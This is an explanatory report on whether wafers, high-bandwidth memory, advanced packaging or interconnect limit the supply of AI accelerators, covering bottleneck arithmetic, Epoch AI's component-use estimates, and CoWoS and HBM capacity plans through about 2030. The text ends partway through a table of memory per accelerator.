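# Whether memory, packaging or interconnect will keep limiting the supply of AI computing power

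## The parts of an AI chip and what it means for one to limit output

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. NVIDIA's GPUs are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. These companies don't manufacture their chips. They rely on other firms for the processor, the memory and the work of joining the two, so an accelerator can ship only when all three are available. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, lists processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the three main bottlenecks and describes the supply of each as tight since 2023. Which parts are scarce, and for how long, affects how fast AI companies can grow and whether governments can influence AI through its hardware.

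The common claim that some part is "the bottleneck" is more complicated than it sounds, so it helps to first follow one accelerator through production.

### From wafer to working server

Production begins with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, on which a factory builds dozens of processor dies at once. Accelerators need leading-edge logic, meaning processor chips made with the most advanced processes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, has about 90% of the world's capacity for these chips. Current accelerators use TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes (the 3-nanometre family is called N3, and N2 comes next). Epoch estimates that the logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships.

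That figure is rough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 10 weeks, counted from wafer completion, and its *FAQ* gives 12. The choice moves consumption from one quarter to another, so a claim about which part was scarce in a particular quarter is less reliable than a claim about a whole year.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is made separately from the processor. It consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and sits beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies dominate the supply of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

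Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory in one unit with very dense wiring. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is the most widely used for accelerators. It places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment, and the HBM has to be available when it starts. TSMC does most of this work itself, though outside packaging firms do some of it.

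A package substrate, a layered board beneath the packaged chips, connects them to the rest of the machine. Many firms are involved in these later stages of production. A November 2026 announcement by NVIDIA lists Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates, Amkor and SPIL for extra packaging, and Foxconn for contract manufacturing.

A finished accelerator is still of little use alone, because the largest AI models do not fit in one chip's memory. It needs interconnect, which consists of the links, switches, cables and optical parts that carry data between accelerators. Some of this hardware uses the same scarce wafers as the accelerators. Chiam and his co-authors list NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch and the signal-processing chips in its newest optical links among the products that use N3.

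Finally, the chip needs a building with electricity and cooling, though this is one of the first things somebody has to order. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, told investors that land, power and the building shell are often two or three years away. A company that wants to switch on a chip in 2028 may therefore have to secure the site well before work on the wafer starts.

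### Output as a minimum

Suppose that in some period the supply of input *i* is *S*ᵢ, and that each accelerator needs an amount *a*ᵢ of it. Then the number of accelerators that the industry can make is

*Q* = min ( *S*₁/*a*₁, *S*₂/*a*₂, …, *S*ₙ/*a*ₙ ).

Each ratio is the number of chips that one input would allow if everything else were plentiful, and the smallest ratio sets output. The amounts *a*ᵢ have to include waste. To find the number of logic wafers needed, Epoch's calculation divides the number of accelerators by the product of how many accelerators' worth of dies fit on a wafer, the share of dies that work, and the share of packages that survive assembly. For illustration, a wafer that holds dies for 30 accelerators yields about 20 if 70% of the dies work and 95% of the packages survive. When a package fails, the die and memory inside are scrapped too, so packaging yield enters the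 calculations for logic, packaging and HBM. A 1% improvement in packaging yield therefore gives 1% more accelerators whichever of the three is short, while more supply of only one of them might not increase output.

Suppose there is enough logic for 1.5 million chips, enough packaging for 1.2 million and enough HBM for 1.0 million. The table gives the number of chips, in millions, that each input allows, and the resulting output.

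| Change | Logic | Packaging | HBM | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Packaging doubles | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HBM rises 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| HBM and packaging both rise 30% | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| HBM and packaging both double | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

At the start, HBM is the binding constraint because it is the only input that raises output when increased alone. Doubling the packaging lines adds no chips. Raising HBM by 30% increases output by only 20%, because packaging limits output to 1.2 million chips. If HBM had risen by exactly 20%, HBM and packaging would have been jointly binding, and increasing either one alone would have added no more chips. Doubling the original output to 2.0 million chips would take twice as much HBM, two thirds more packaging and a third more logic.

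The same arithmetic gives the value of one more unit of a scarce part. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000, its other parts cost $6,000, and it needs eight stacks of HBM (again, made-up figures). Each extra stack is then worth up to $3,000 to the chip's designer, whatever it cost to make, while an extra packaging slot is worth nothing because there is no memory to go with it. The supplier of the scarce part can charge far above its costs, and the profit beyond its normal return is called a scarcity rent. Once HBM supply has grown by 20%, the value of another stack drops abruptly to zero until somebody adds packaging.

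A soft constraint is a scarce input that AI buyers can still get more of by outbidding other users, so its supply to AI isn't fixed. Epoch classes leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025 this way. TSMC's lines were heavily used, but accelerators took only around a tenth of the output, and the rest went into phones, PCs and other products whose makers could be outbid. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely to AI, so an accelerator designer who bids more for them mostly takes them from another designer, and the total number of accelerators hardly changes. A constraint can also become less soft as AI's share of the output grows. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and far more in 2027, which would leave less capacity to win from phone makers.

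The inputs also depend on each other, which the formula does not show. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines with no wafers to package would waste money. If suppliers generally plan this way, the parts that are not limiting output will tend to have only a little spare capacity. That would explain why easing a shortage of one part so often leads to a shortage of another, even when nobody has made a mistake.

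### Chips made, chips running and useful work

The minimum above counts accelerators leaving the factory. Much of the public argument about bottlenecks is instead about how many accelerators are switched on, or how much work each one does. These three quantities can have different limits at the same time.

The number of chips running depends on the accelerators delivered so far, the network equipment to connect them, and the powered space to house them. Comparing data centres with factories takes care, because a data centre holds a stock of chips while a factory produces a flow. For a planned US site at Portsmouth, NVIDIA has given figures of an initial 4.25 gigawatts and about 1.5 million GPUs for each generation of hardware. If both figures describe the same build, each GPU needs a little under 3 kilowatts, including cooling, networking and everything else, and each gigawatt that arrives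 late leaves about 350,000 GPUs without powered space.

NVIDIA's August 2026 forecast is some evidence that parts were a tighter limit overall than land and power that year, even if particular buyers were short of buildings. The company expected its revenue to grow by about 70% in its fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027, while its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. It called the lower figure supply-constrained. Asked about the gap, Huang mentioned both the parts supply chain and land and power, and did not single one out. But customers who could not house any more accelerators would presumably stop asking for them, and these customers were asking for more than NVIDIA could deliver. This evidence comes from a seller with an incentive to stress demand, and the 70% does not measure growth in the number of chips, because revenue also reflects price rises, processors other than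 accelerators, and networking gear.

Useful work per chip brings in a second minimum. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, set out the standard way to estimate it, the roofline model:

throughput ≤ min ( *P*, *B* × *I* ).

*P* is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, *B* is its memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second it can read), and *I* is the number of operations the task performs for each byte read. For example, a hypothetical chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second and read 5 trillion bytes per second reaches its peak only on tasks with at least 200 operations per byte. On a task with 50 operations per byte, it does 250 trillion operations per second, a quarter of its advertised peak. Doubling the bandwidth would double the chip's output on that task, while doubling the processor's speed would not increase it.

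Either arithmetic or memory bandwidth can limit a language model, depending on what it is doing. When it reads a prompt, it handles all the words in parallel and reuses each piece of data many times, so arithmetic is the limit. When it writes an answer, it produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights again, along with a growing record of the conversation, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit. When a model is spread over many chips, slow links between them can also limit output.

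Interconnect and memory bandwidth can limit the useful work every accelerator does without reducing the number that factories ship. "Memory is the bottleneck" can therefore mean that memory limits how much each chip does or how many chips get made. Patel and Singh conflate the two when they take the HBM shortage that began in 2025 as a strong signal that memory has become the binding constraint "both economically and technically". The technical claim rests on the roofline argument and would remain true even if HBM were plentiful. The economic claim is about how many stacks three companies can produce, and that constraint could end while bandwidth still limited how fast chips produce answers.

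Putting more HBM on each chip lets the chip do more, but when HBM supply is the limit, it also reduces the number of chips the industry can make. NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its older H200 carries 141, so the memory in 1,000 B300s would fill about 2,040 H200s. Comparing accelerator counts across generations can therefore overstate or understate the change in computing power.

### Where the minimum model fails

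The formula assumes a fixed recipe for each chip, but designers can change it. The simplest change is to put less memory on each chip. A more radical one is to hold the model's data in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor die itself, which reduces the need for HBM but takes more logic silicon per unit of memory. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, which uses this approach, was in full production by August 2026, though Huang expected the vast majority of data centres to use only the company's HBM-based Vera Rubin systems. Designers can also change the packaging method, and Amazon and Google have begun to use EMIB, a rival method from Intel, for some of their chips. All these changes take engineering time, so the recipe is nearly fixed over a quarter but much more flexible over several years.

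Buyers can also take wafer capacity from phones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators would provide enough logic for about 0.7 million more of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. They note that those chips would still need memory and packaging. In the illustrative case above, where HBM limits output, the extra wafers would add no accelerators.

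Memory makers could make a similar switch, but less efficiently. The same analysts estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free DRAM bits equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. At a trade ratio of three, however, the wafers used for those bits would make only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. The analysts' base case was a smaller fall of 10 to 15%. Memory makers would also want to be paid to switch, because by March 2026 ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts.

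Stockpiles let output temporarily exceed what the formula gives for current supply. A designer with HBM in a warehouse can keep shipping after deliveries fall short, until that stock runs out. NVIDIA held $32 billion of inventory in August 2026, which it attributed to preparations for Vera Rubin. Building a stockpile makes a part look scarcer than current production alone would, so Epoch AI has to guess how much of NVIDIA's inventory is HBM to say how tight memory was at the end of 2025. Stocks of one part cannot replace another. Unexpected extra HBM can become extra accelerators two months later only if someone already has spare logic dies, since those take longer to make.

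Over longer periods, more spending can increase supply. NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory, according to its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. These commitments secure a share of suppliers' future output and give suppliers a reason to build more capacity, but new capacity is slow to arrive. Under its November 2026 agreement with NVIDIA, Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to the company by more than 3.5 times, with a target date of the third quarter of 2028.

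## Packaging: the shortage of 2023 to 2025 and the expansion since

### Why packaging ran short first

Packaging was the first of the three main parts to hold back the others, mainly because HBM gets its speed from having so many wires. Most generations have 1,024 data connections per stack and the newest, HBM4, has 2,048, so a processor with eight stacks needs at least 8,000 of them, all very short. An ordinary package attaches chips directly to a substrate of resin and copper, and its wiring is far too coarse for that. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, puts the interconnect density of its own dense-wiring method at roughly 50 times that of conventional flip-chip packaging, or more than 200 times with silicon bridges added.

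To make a CoWoS package, TSMC bonds the processor and memory dies to the silicon interposer through microscopic solder bumps, then bonds the interposer to the substrate. Because TSMC makes interposers on 300-millimetre wafers, analysts count packaging capacity in wafers too. Other ways of connecting HBM to a processor, including Intel's EMIB, were available only in limited volumes in 2023, so most designers who wanted HBM depended on CoWoS.

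TSMC had developed CoWoS for a small market and already made the processor wafers, so nobody had much reason to build a second large source. When demand jumped, AI chip designers had no large group of other CoWoS users to outbid, whereas for logic wafers they could outbid phone makers.

### Epoch AI's study of component use

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest accelerator designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, meaning wafers from 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

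Each part enters production at a different time, so the study compares the chips made in 2025 with the supply of each part when it was needed.

| Part | How Epoch estimated supply | Period | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue from these processes divided by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up for other manufacturers | September 2024 to August 2025 | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
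| HBM | Micron's public estimates of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025 | November 2024 to November 2025 | $31.6 billion |
| CoWoS | Analysts' year-end capacity figures, with a straight line drawn between them | Shifted eight weeks earlier than shipment | 580,000–625,000 wafers |

For demand, Epoch started with its own estimates of chip sales, which draw on financial filings and analyst reports. It added chips and parts that NVIDIA and AMD were holding in inventory, then converted everything into wafers and memory using each chip's die size, yields, packages per wafer and HBM content. Almost none of these inputs is known exactly, so Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each uncertain input a range with a most likely value, sampled all the ranges at random many times, and recalculated the shares each time. The published shares are the medians of these results.

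The study has several weak points, most of which Epoch lists. Companies report revenue by business segment, so its chip counts depend on assumed prices and an assumed product mix. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what the company's inventory contains, and Epoch assumes that half of the unfinished goods are bare logic dies and half are nearly complete packages. Epoch leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably understates their consumption. The simulation also draws each input independently. If the same analysts are too optimistic about several inputs, the true uncertainty is wider than the simulated range.

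Total capacity is the least certain packaging figure because TSMC doesn't publish it. If true capacity was 10% larger than analysts estimated, the four designers' share of it would be 84% rather than 92%.

Epoch AI's later work shows a difference of about that size. Its explorer, which tracks the same parts by quarter, shows the four designers taking nearly all CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI says the shortage then eased as TSMC expanded, with the four still taking roughly 80 to 85% of supply. Timing may explain some of the gap between this share and "over 90%", since the study's period includes the tightest months. The two calculations also treat inventory differently, but the explorer adds an estimate for Google and Amazon chips still in production, which should raise its share. The safest reading is that the four took between four fifths and nearly all of the year's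 capacity.

Whether packaging was still short depends on what happened to the rest. The explorer labels it "Other", which Epoch AI says may include designers it doesn't track, idle capacity, stocks held by partners and error. Epoch's simulations give almost no chance that the four designers' demand exceeded CoWoS supply over the whole of 2025, so the remainder is probably real. It comes to 90,000 to 120,000 wafers, or 15 to 20% of about 600,000. Epoch's data can't show whether other customers used this capacity or it stood idle. Packaging was full if they used it, but if it stood idle, something else was limiting output, most likely HBM, which was in tighter supply from the first quarter of 2025.

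### Capacity since 2023

CoWoS capacity grew about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026.

| Date | Wafers per month | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 |
| End of 2026 (estimate) | about 130,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 (plan) | at least 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | 1.3 |

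The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, one of the sources behind Epoch's study. Nenni's estimate for 2026 was 90,000 to 110,000, and later estimates were higher. In March 2026, *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. In June, a Taiwanese newspaper put the year's capacity at 120,000 to 140,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The estimate of 130,000 and the 2028 plan come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. The 2027 figure is "market chatter" reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

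The later rows rest largely on unconfirmed supply-chain reports, but they fit TSMC's public statements. In May 2026 TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Growth of 80% a year for five years is about a 19-fold increase. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, it must have been at most about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023.

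Capacity plans have proved both too high and too low. In 2024, TechPowerUp reported a forecast that capacity would reach 80,000 in 2025. Actual capacity fell short of that, but in 2026 it is exceeding earlier expectations.

TSMC could grow this fast partly because packaging capacity is cheaper to add than chipmaking capacity. Equipment vendors cited by TrendForce say this is because CoWoS doesn't use EUV machines, which leading-edge logic needs and which cost more than $150 million each.

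The size of the remaining shortage is uncertain, although one estimate is widely repeated. In June, TrendForce's news service, which operates separately from its researchers, reported that the CoWoS gap was about 20% and would shrink to about 10% by the end of 2026. It attributed these numbers to institutional investors quoted in the Taiwanese press. TrendForce's researchers have been more cautious. Their *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) gives no percentage for the gap. They expected the severe shortage to begin easing "slightly" by 2027, as orders spilled over to other packagers and TSMC carried out a plan to expand CoWoS by more than 60%.

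Even if the investors are right, a 10% gap could easily last beyond 2027. If a tenth of demand is unmet at the start of the year and capacity then grows by 60%, the gap closes only if demand, measured in wafers, grows by no more than 44%. That demand can rise even if customers order no more chips, because the packages are getting bigger.

### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

Engineers measure an interposer's area in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a single lithography exposure can cover, normally 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it was producing 5-reticle packages in volume and developing 9- and 14-reticle versions (transcribed by 张 in *台积电法说会*). Other accounts put the current product at 5.5 reticles. TSMC wants to have the 14-reticle version, with 20 stacks of HBM, in 2028.

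The table shows how many interposers of each size fit on a round wafer with a 3-millimetre margin at the edge. The last column gives the number that fit on a square panel 310 millimetres wide, the format TSMC has chosen for its next packaging method. The interposer shapes are assumptions, and real ones vary.

| Interposer | Dimensions (mm) | Per wafer | Share of wafer used | Per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
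| 5 reticles | 65.5 × 65.5 | 12 | 73% | 16 |
| 9 reticles | 87.9 × 87.9 | 5 | 55% | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 100 × 120 | 3 | 51% | 6 |

Enlarging the interposer from 5 to 14 reticles cuts the number of packages per wafer by three quarters, from twelve to three. Computing power per wafer falls much less, because each large package holds more silicon. The twelve small interposers carry 60 reticles' worth of chips and the three large ones carry 42. This 30% loss occurs entirely because large rectangles fit badly into a circle.

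As packages get larger, TSMC could double its CoWoS capacity and still ship fewer accelerators. At 5 reticles per package, 130,000 wafers a month would make 1.56 million packages. If every package had grown to 9 reticles by the time capacity reached 260,000 wafers a month, output would be 1.3 million packages, although their total silicon area would be 50% greater. The actual mix of sizes will fall between these two cases, because designers won't all move to the largest size at once.

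Projections for 2027 suggest that the smaller sizes will still dominate. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that 26 million high-end accelerators will ship that year and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them, or about 22 million. Investors cited by TrendForce expected capacity of around 2 million units in 2027. If those units are wafers, TSMC would get about 11 accelerators from each.

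Larger packages with more HBM also slow production, because each tool processes fewer of them per hour and they take longer to test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). TrendForce reports that TSMC's yield has so far stayed above 98% for packages of 5.5 reticles, but a failed package at 14 reticles could waste 20 stacks of scarce memory.

### Four ways to add capacity

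TSMC can expand its own packaging capacity fastest in finished buildings, where it waits mainly for tools. Tool lead times were at least seven to nine months in July 2026, according to Chen, and six to eight months in October, according to HardverFokusz.hu. HardverFokusz.hu also reports that a new plant takes three years to ramp up. At that pace, TSMC can meet the 2027 target only with buildings that were finished or well advanced in 2026, and a plant approved at the end of 2026 wouldn't reach full output until about the end of 2029.

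Money doesn't seem to be limiting the expansion of packaging. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC set its capital budget for the year at $60 to $64 billion, with 10 to 20%, or at most $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It plans a combined 13 plants for leading-edge wafers and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and more in Arizona. TSMC expected to start building its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and in the meantime some wafers made there have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

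The main **outside packagers** are ASE and its sister company SPIL in Taiwan, and Amkor in the United States. The June press estimate put these firms' new capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, roughly 40% on top of TSMC's own. Much of their work is on chips other than accelerators, which limits how far this capacity eases the accelerator shortage. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that by November TSMC's CoWoS lines were full and it was serving accelerator customers first, so orders for server CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run alongside accelerators) were moving to outside firms. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL to overtake Amkor in this kind of capacity in 2027.

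Accelerators are sometimes packaged outside TSMC. NVIDIA used Amkor to package H200 chips meant for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. ASE and SPIL also have their own methods that could replace CoWoS for some designs. Still, if DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 is right, companies other than TSMC will package fewer than 4 million of that year's 26 million accelerators.

**Intel's EMIB** replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two chips need to exchange data. This should make the package cheaper if yields are similar. It also avoids the problem of fitting large rectangular interposers onto a round wafer. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) gives growing package size as the reason some cloud companies were considering switching to EMIB for their own chips.

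EMIB-T, the version Intel is preparing for large AI packages, was due to exceed 8 reticles in size in 2026 and 12 by 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company was working towards high-volume production in time for customers' 2027 launches. TrendForce cautions that nobody has fully validated EMIB-T's performance and reliability at scale. EMIB-T also puts more of the manufacturing difficulty into the substrate, and substrates are in short supply too.

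**Panels.** TSMC's next method, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), replaces the round wafer with the square panel in the table above. A panel has 36% more area than a wafer. It holds a third more of the 5-reticle interposers and twice as many of the 14-reticle ones, so its advantage increases as packages grow. TSMC aims for pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026), and NVIDIA's Feynman platform may be the first to use it.

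The main technical obstacle is warpage. The materials in a package expand by different amounts when heated, so a large panel bends and its features no longer line up. Glass cores would be flatter, but it is hard to drill and plate tiny holes through glass without cracking it, and TrendForce doesn't expect commercial-scale production until after 2030. Panels can therefore add very little to supply before 2029. In a forecast carried by I-Connect007 in September 2026, TrendForce expects CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS, to remain the mainstream choice for AI chips through 2028.

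### Whether packaging still limits output

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and wafers as the dominant bottleneck. Most evidence since then suggests that packaging was still in short supply. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an analyst who asked about competition from EMIB-T that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply. In October Tom's Hardware covered reports that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which the company had not confirmed (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

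Full lines and rising prices don't show that packaging alone was the limit, because they would also appear if packaging and wafers were running out together. A better test is whether more packaging alone would produce more accelerators. On that question, the rest of Wei's answer is better evidence than the quotation. He said he welcomed EMIB-T because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which only makes sense if some customers could get wafers but had nowhere to package them. This isn't conclusive, since Wei had a reason to sound relaxed about a competitor, but admitting that his own company was holding customers back is an odd way to play down a threat.

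Chiam and colleagues linked the easing to TSMC's practice of planning CoWoS around its N3 wafer supply. This link is probably real, but it may be weaker in 2026 than they suggest, because CoWoS also packages dies made on other processes. They expected NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which use an older process, to outsell the N3-based Rubin that year. CPUs also add to demand for CoWoS. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that processors for AI agents will raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce NVIDIA's share.

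The CPUs also make packaging a less rigid constraint than it was in 2024, because accelerators now share the lines with a product that TSMC can send elsewhere for packaging, as it was doing by November. This flexibility is limited because AI data centres need the CPUs too, and Wei told investors that TSMC was allocating wafers to keep the different processors in balance.

On this evidence, packaging was probably limiting output alongside wafers or memory in the second half of 2026, at least for some customers. If TSMC sizes CoWoS capacity to match its wafer supply, any later spare packaging capacity will be small and deliberate. A sudden gain in N3 output would use it up, and TSMC would then need at least six to nine months to add more, because new packaging tools take that long to arrive.

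## High-bandwidth memory: planned capacity against demand to 2030

HBM supply is harder to expand than packaging capacity because HBM starts as DRAM wafers, which only a full-scale chip factory can make. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, had 56.4% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures in its US share prospectus (*Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, 2026). In October the company said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. How long that gap lasts depends on when new factories deliver HBM stacks that customers accept and how much memory designers put on each accelerator.

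### Why supply grows slowly

To make HBM, a memory company etches microscopic holes through DRAM dies, fills them with metal, and stacks the dies on a base die that passes data to and from the processor. One bad joint can ruin a whole stack, so taller stacks fail more often. If each die bonds successfully 99% of the time, 92% of 8-die stacks work, compared with 89% of 12-die stacks and 85% of 16-die stacks. At 98% per die, the figures are 85%, 78% and 72%.

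Improving yields is the fastest way to add supply because it requires no new construction. SK Hynix said in October that its HBM4 yields had exceeded its plan and that it had raised its target (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). But a company whose stack yield is already 89% can increase its output by at most about 13% this way.

A bigger obstacle is the trade ratio, the wafer capacity needed for a bit of HBM relative to a bit of ordinary DRAM. It is about three, partly because the holes and extra wiring take up space on each die and partly because some stacks fail. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four as production moved to HBM4 in 2026, and to rise again with HBM4E in 2027. At a ratio of four, a factory needs a third more wafers than at three to make the same amount of HBM. Samsung expects further increases because the dies for HBM4E and its successor,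 HBM5, are larger and have more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*).

A working stack also has to be fast enough. NVIDIA wanted about 11 gigabits per second through each of HBM4's 2,048 data connections. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach this speed at acceptable yields and that Micron was behind the two Korean companies. Customers test each supplier's stacks before accepting them and repeat the tests for each generation. Samsung was shipping HBM4E samples by July 2026 but plans to begin mass production only in the first half of 2027.

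Building the factory causes the longest delay. Memory makers halted new factories in 2023, when they were losing money, according to *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a summary by the investment newsletter upcurious of an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel. SK Hynix alone lost 9.1 trillion won that year. On Samsung's July 2026 earnings call, the head of its memory business said a new factory takes more than three years to start production. A company that noticed the HBM shortage in early 2025 and immediately started building on an empty site would get its first wafers in 2028.

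Memory makers used to get much of their growth without new buildings, by shrinking memory cells so that each wafer held more bits. Shrinking now adds less with each new process. SK Hynix gave this as one reason why more investment and more factories would not increase supply proportionately.

### What the three companies plan to build

Announcements about new memory capacity mix together approved spending, finished buildings, installed tools and output that customers have accepted. Only accepted output increases the supply of accelerators, and it can come years after the spending is approved.

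SK Hynix's prospectus gives dates for most of its projects, and 권 and 박 report its October plans for M17. Micron described its plans for Idaho and New York in its *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Three months later, it brought the first Idaho plant forward to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). Upcurious gives Micron's dates for Taiwan and Singapore. Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would resume building its fifth line at Pyeongtaek.

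| Plant | Work | Progress and planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, mainly for HBM | Cleanroom opened October 2025; first wafers started early 2026; full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first factory | DRAM | Construction began February 2025; first cleanroom early 2027 |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | New factory | Shell brought forward; cleanrooms to open in phases |
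| SK Hynix P&T7, Cheongju | Packaging | Building finished by end of 2027 |
| SK Hynix Indiana | Packaging | Operations from second half of 2028 |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, fifth line | Memory | Operation planned for 2028 |
| Micron Idaho, first factory | DRAM | First wafers mid-2027 |
| Micron Singapore | HBM packaging | Meaningful contribution in 2027 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Meaningful shipments in fiscal 2028, which starts in autumn 2027 |
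| Micron Idaho, second factory | DRAM | In design in September 2025; output after 2028 |
| Micron New York | DRAM | In environmental review in September 2025 |

SK Hynix opened its M15X cleanroom in October 2025, began processing wafers within about five months and expects to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, some 14 months after the opening. At that pace, the first cleanroom at Yongin would reach full capacity around the spring of 2028. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the first phase at Yongin will go into "full-scale operation" in 2027, which is consistent with the 2028 estimate if the phrase means that regular production will have begun. Yongin is unlikely to reach full capacity faster than M15X, because it is an entirely new site and M15X extends an existing one.

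The planned spending is large, but it is a poor guide to capacity in any particular year. SK Hynix approved 20 trillion won for M15X, 31 trillion for the first phase at Yongin and 19 trillion for P&T7, according to Digital Today. Its July share sale was to help fund 45.5 trillion won of Korean production facilities and 11.9 trillion won of EUV machines, all due by 2030, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Registration filing summary* (2026). Samsung has budgeted 76.8 trillion won for its chip division in 2026, which covers logic as well as memory, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Samsung also told investors that the industry's extra spending in 2027 would add little to memory output in 2028.

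New supply before 2028 comes mostly from M15X and from better use of existing factories. Yongin, Idaho, Tongluo and Pyeongtaek can add substantial supply in 2028, and most of the capacity that companies approve now will increase supply in 2029 and 2030. SK Hynix says it plans to double its production capacity (Fortune, 2026). If it did so between 2026 and 2030, its capacity would grow by about 19% a year.

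SK Hynix can also decide later whether to add some of the 2029 and 2030 supply. It is building the shells at Yongin and M17 early, but will open cleanrooms in stages and install tools according to demand. It can therefore respond to a surge faster than if it had yet to start building, or leave a finished shell empty if demand is weak.

### Accelerators times gigabytes

Demand for HBM in any year is the number of accelerators multiplied by the memory on each. Memory per chip has grown quickly.

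| Accelerator | HBM (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 192 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 288 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra, as first planned | more than 1,000 |
| AMD MI350 | 288 |
| AMD MI400 | 432 |

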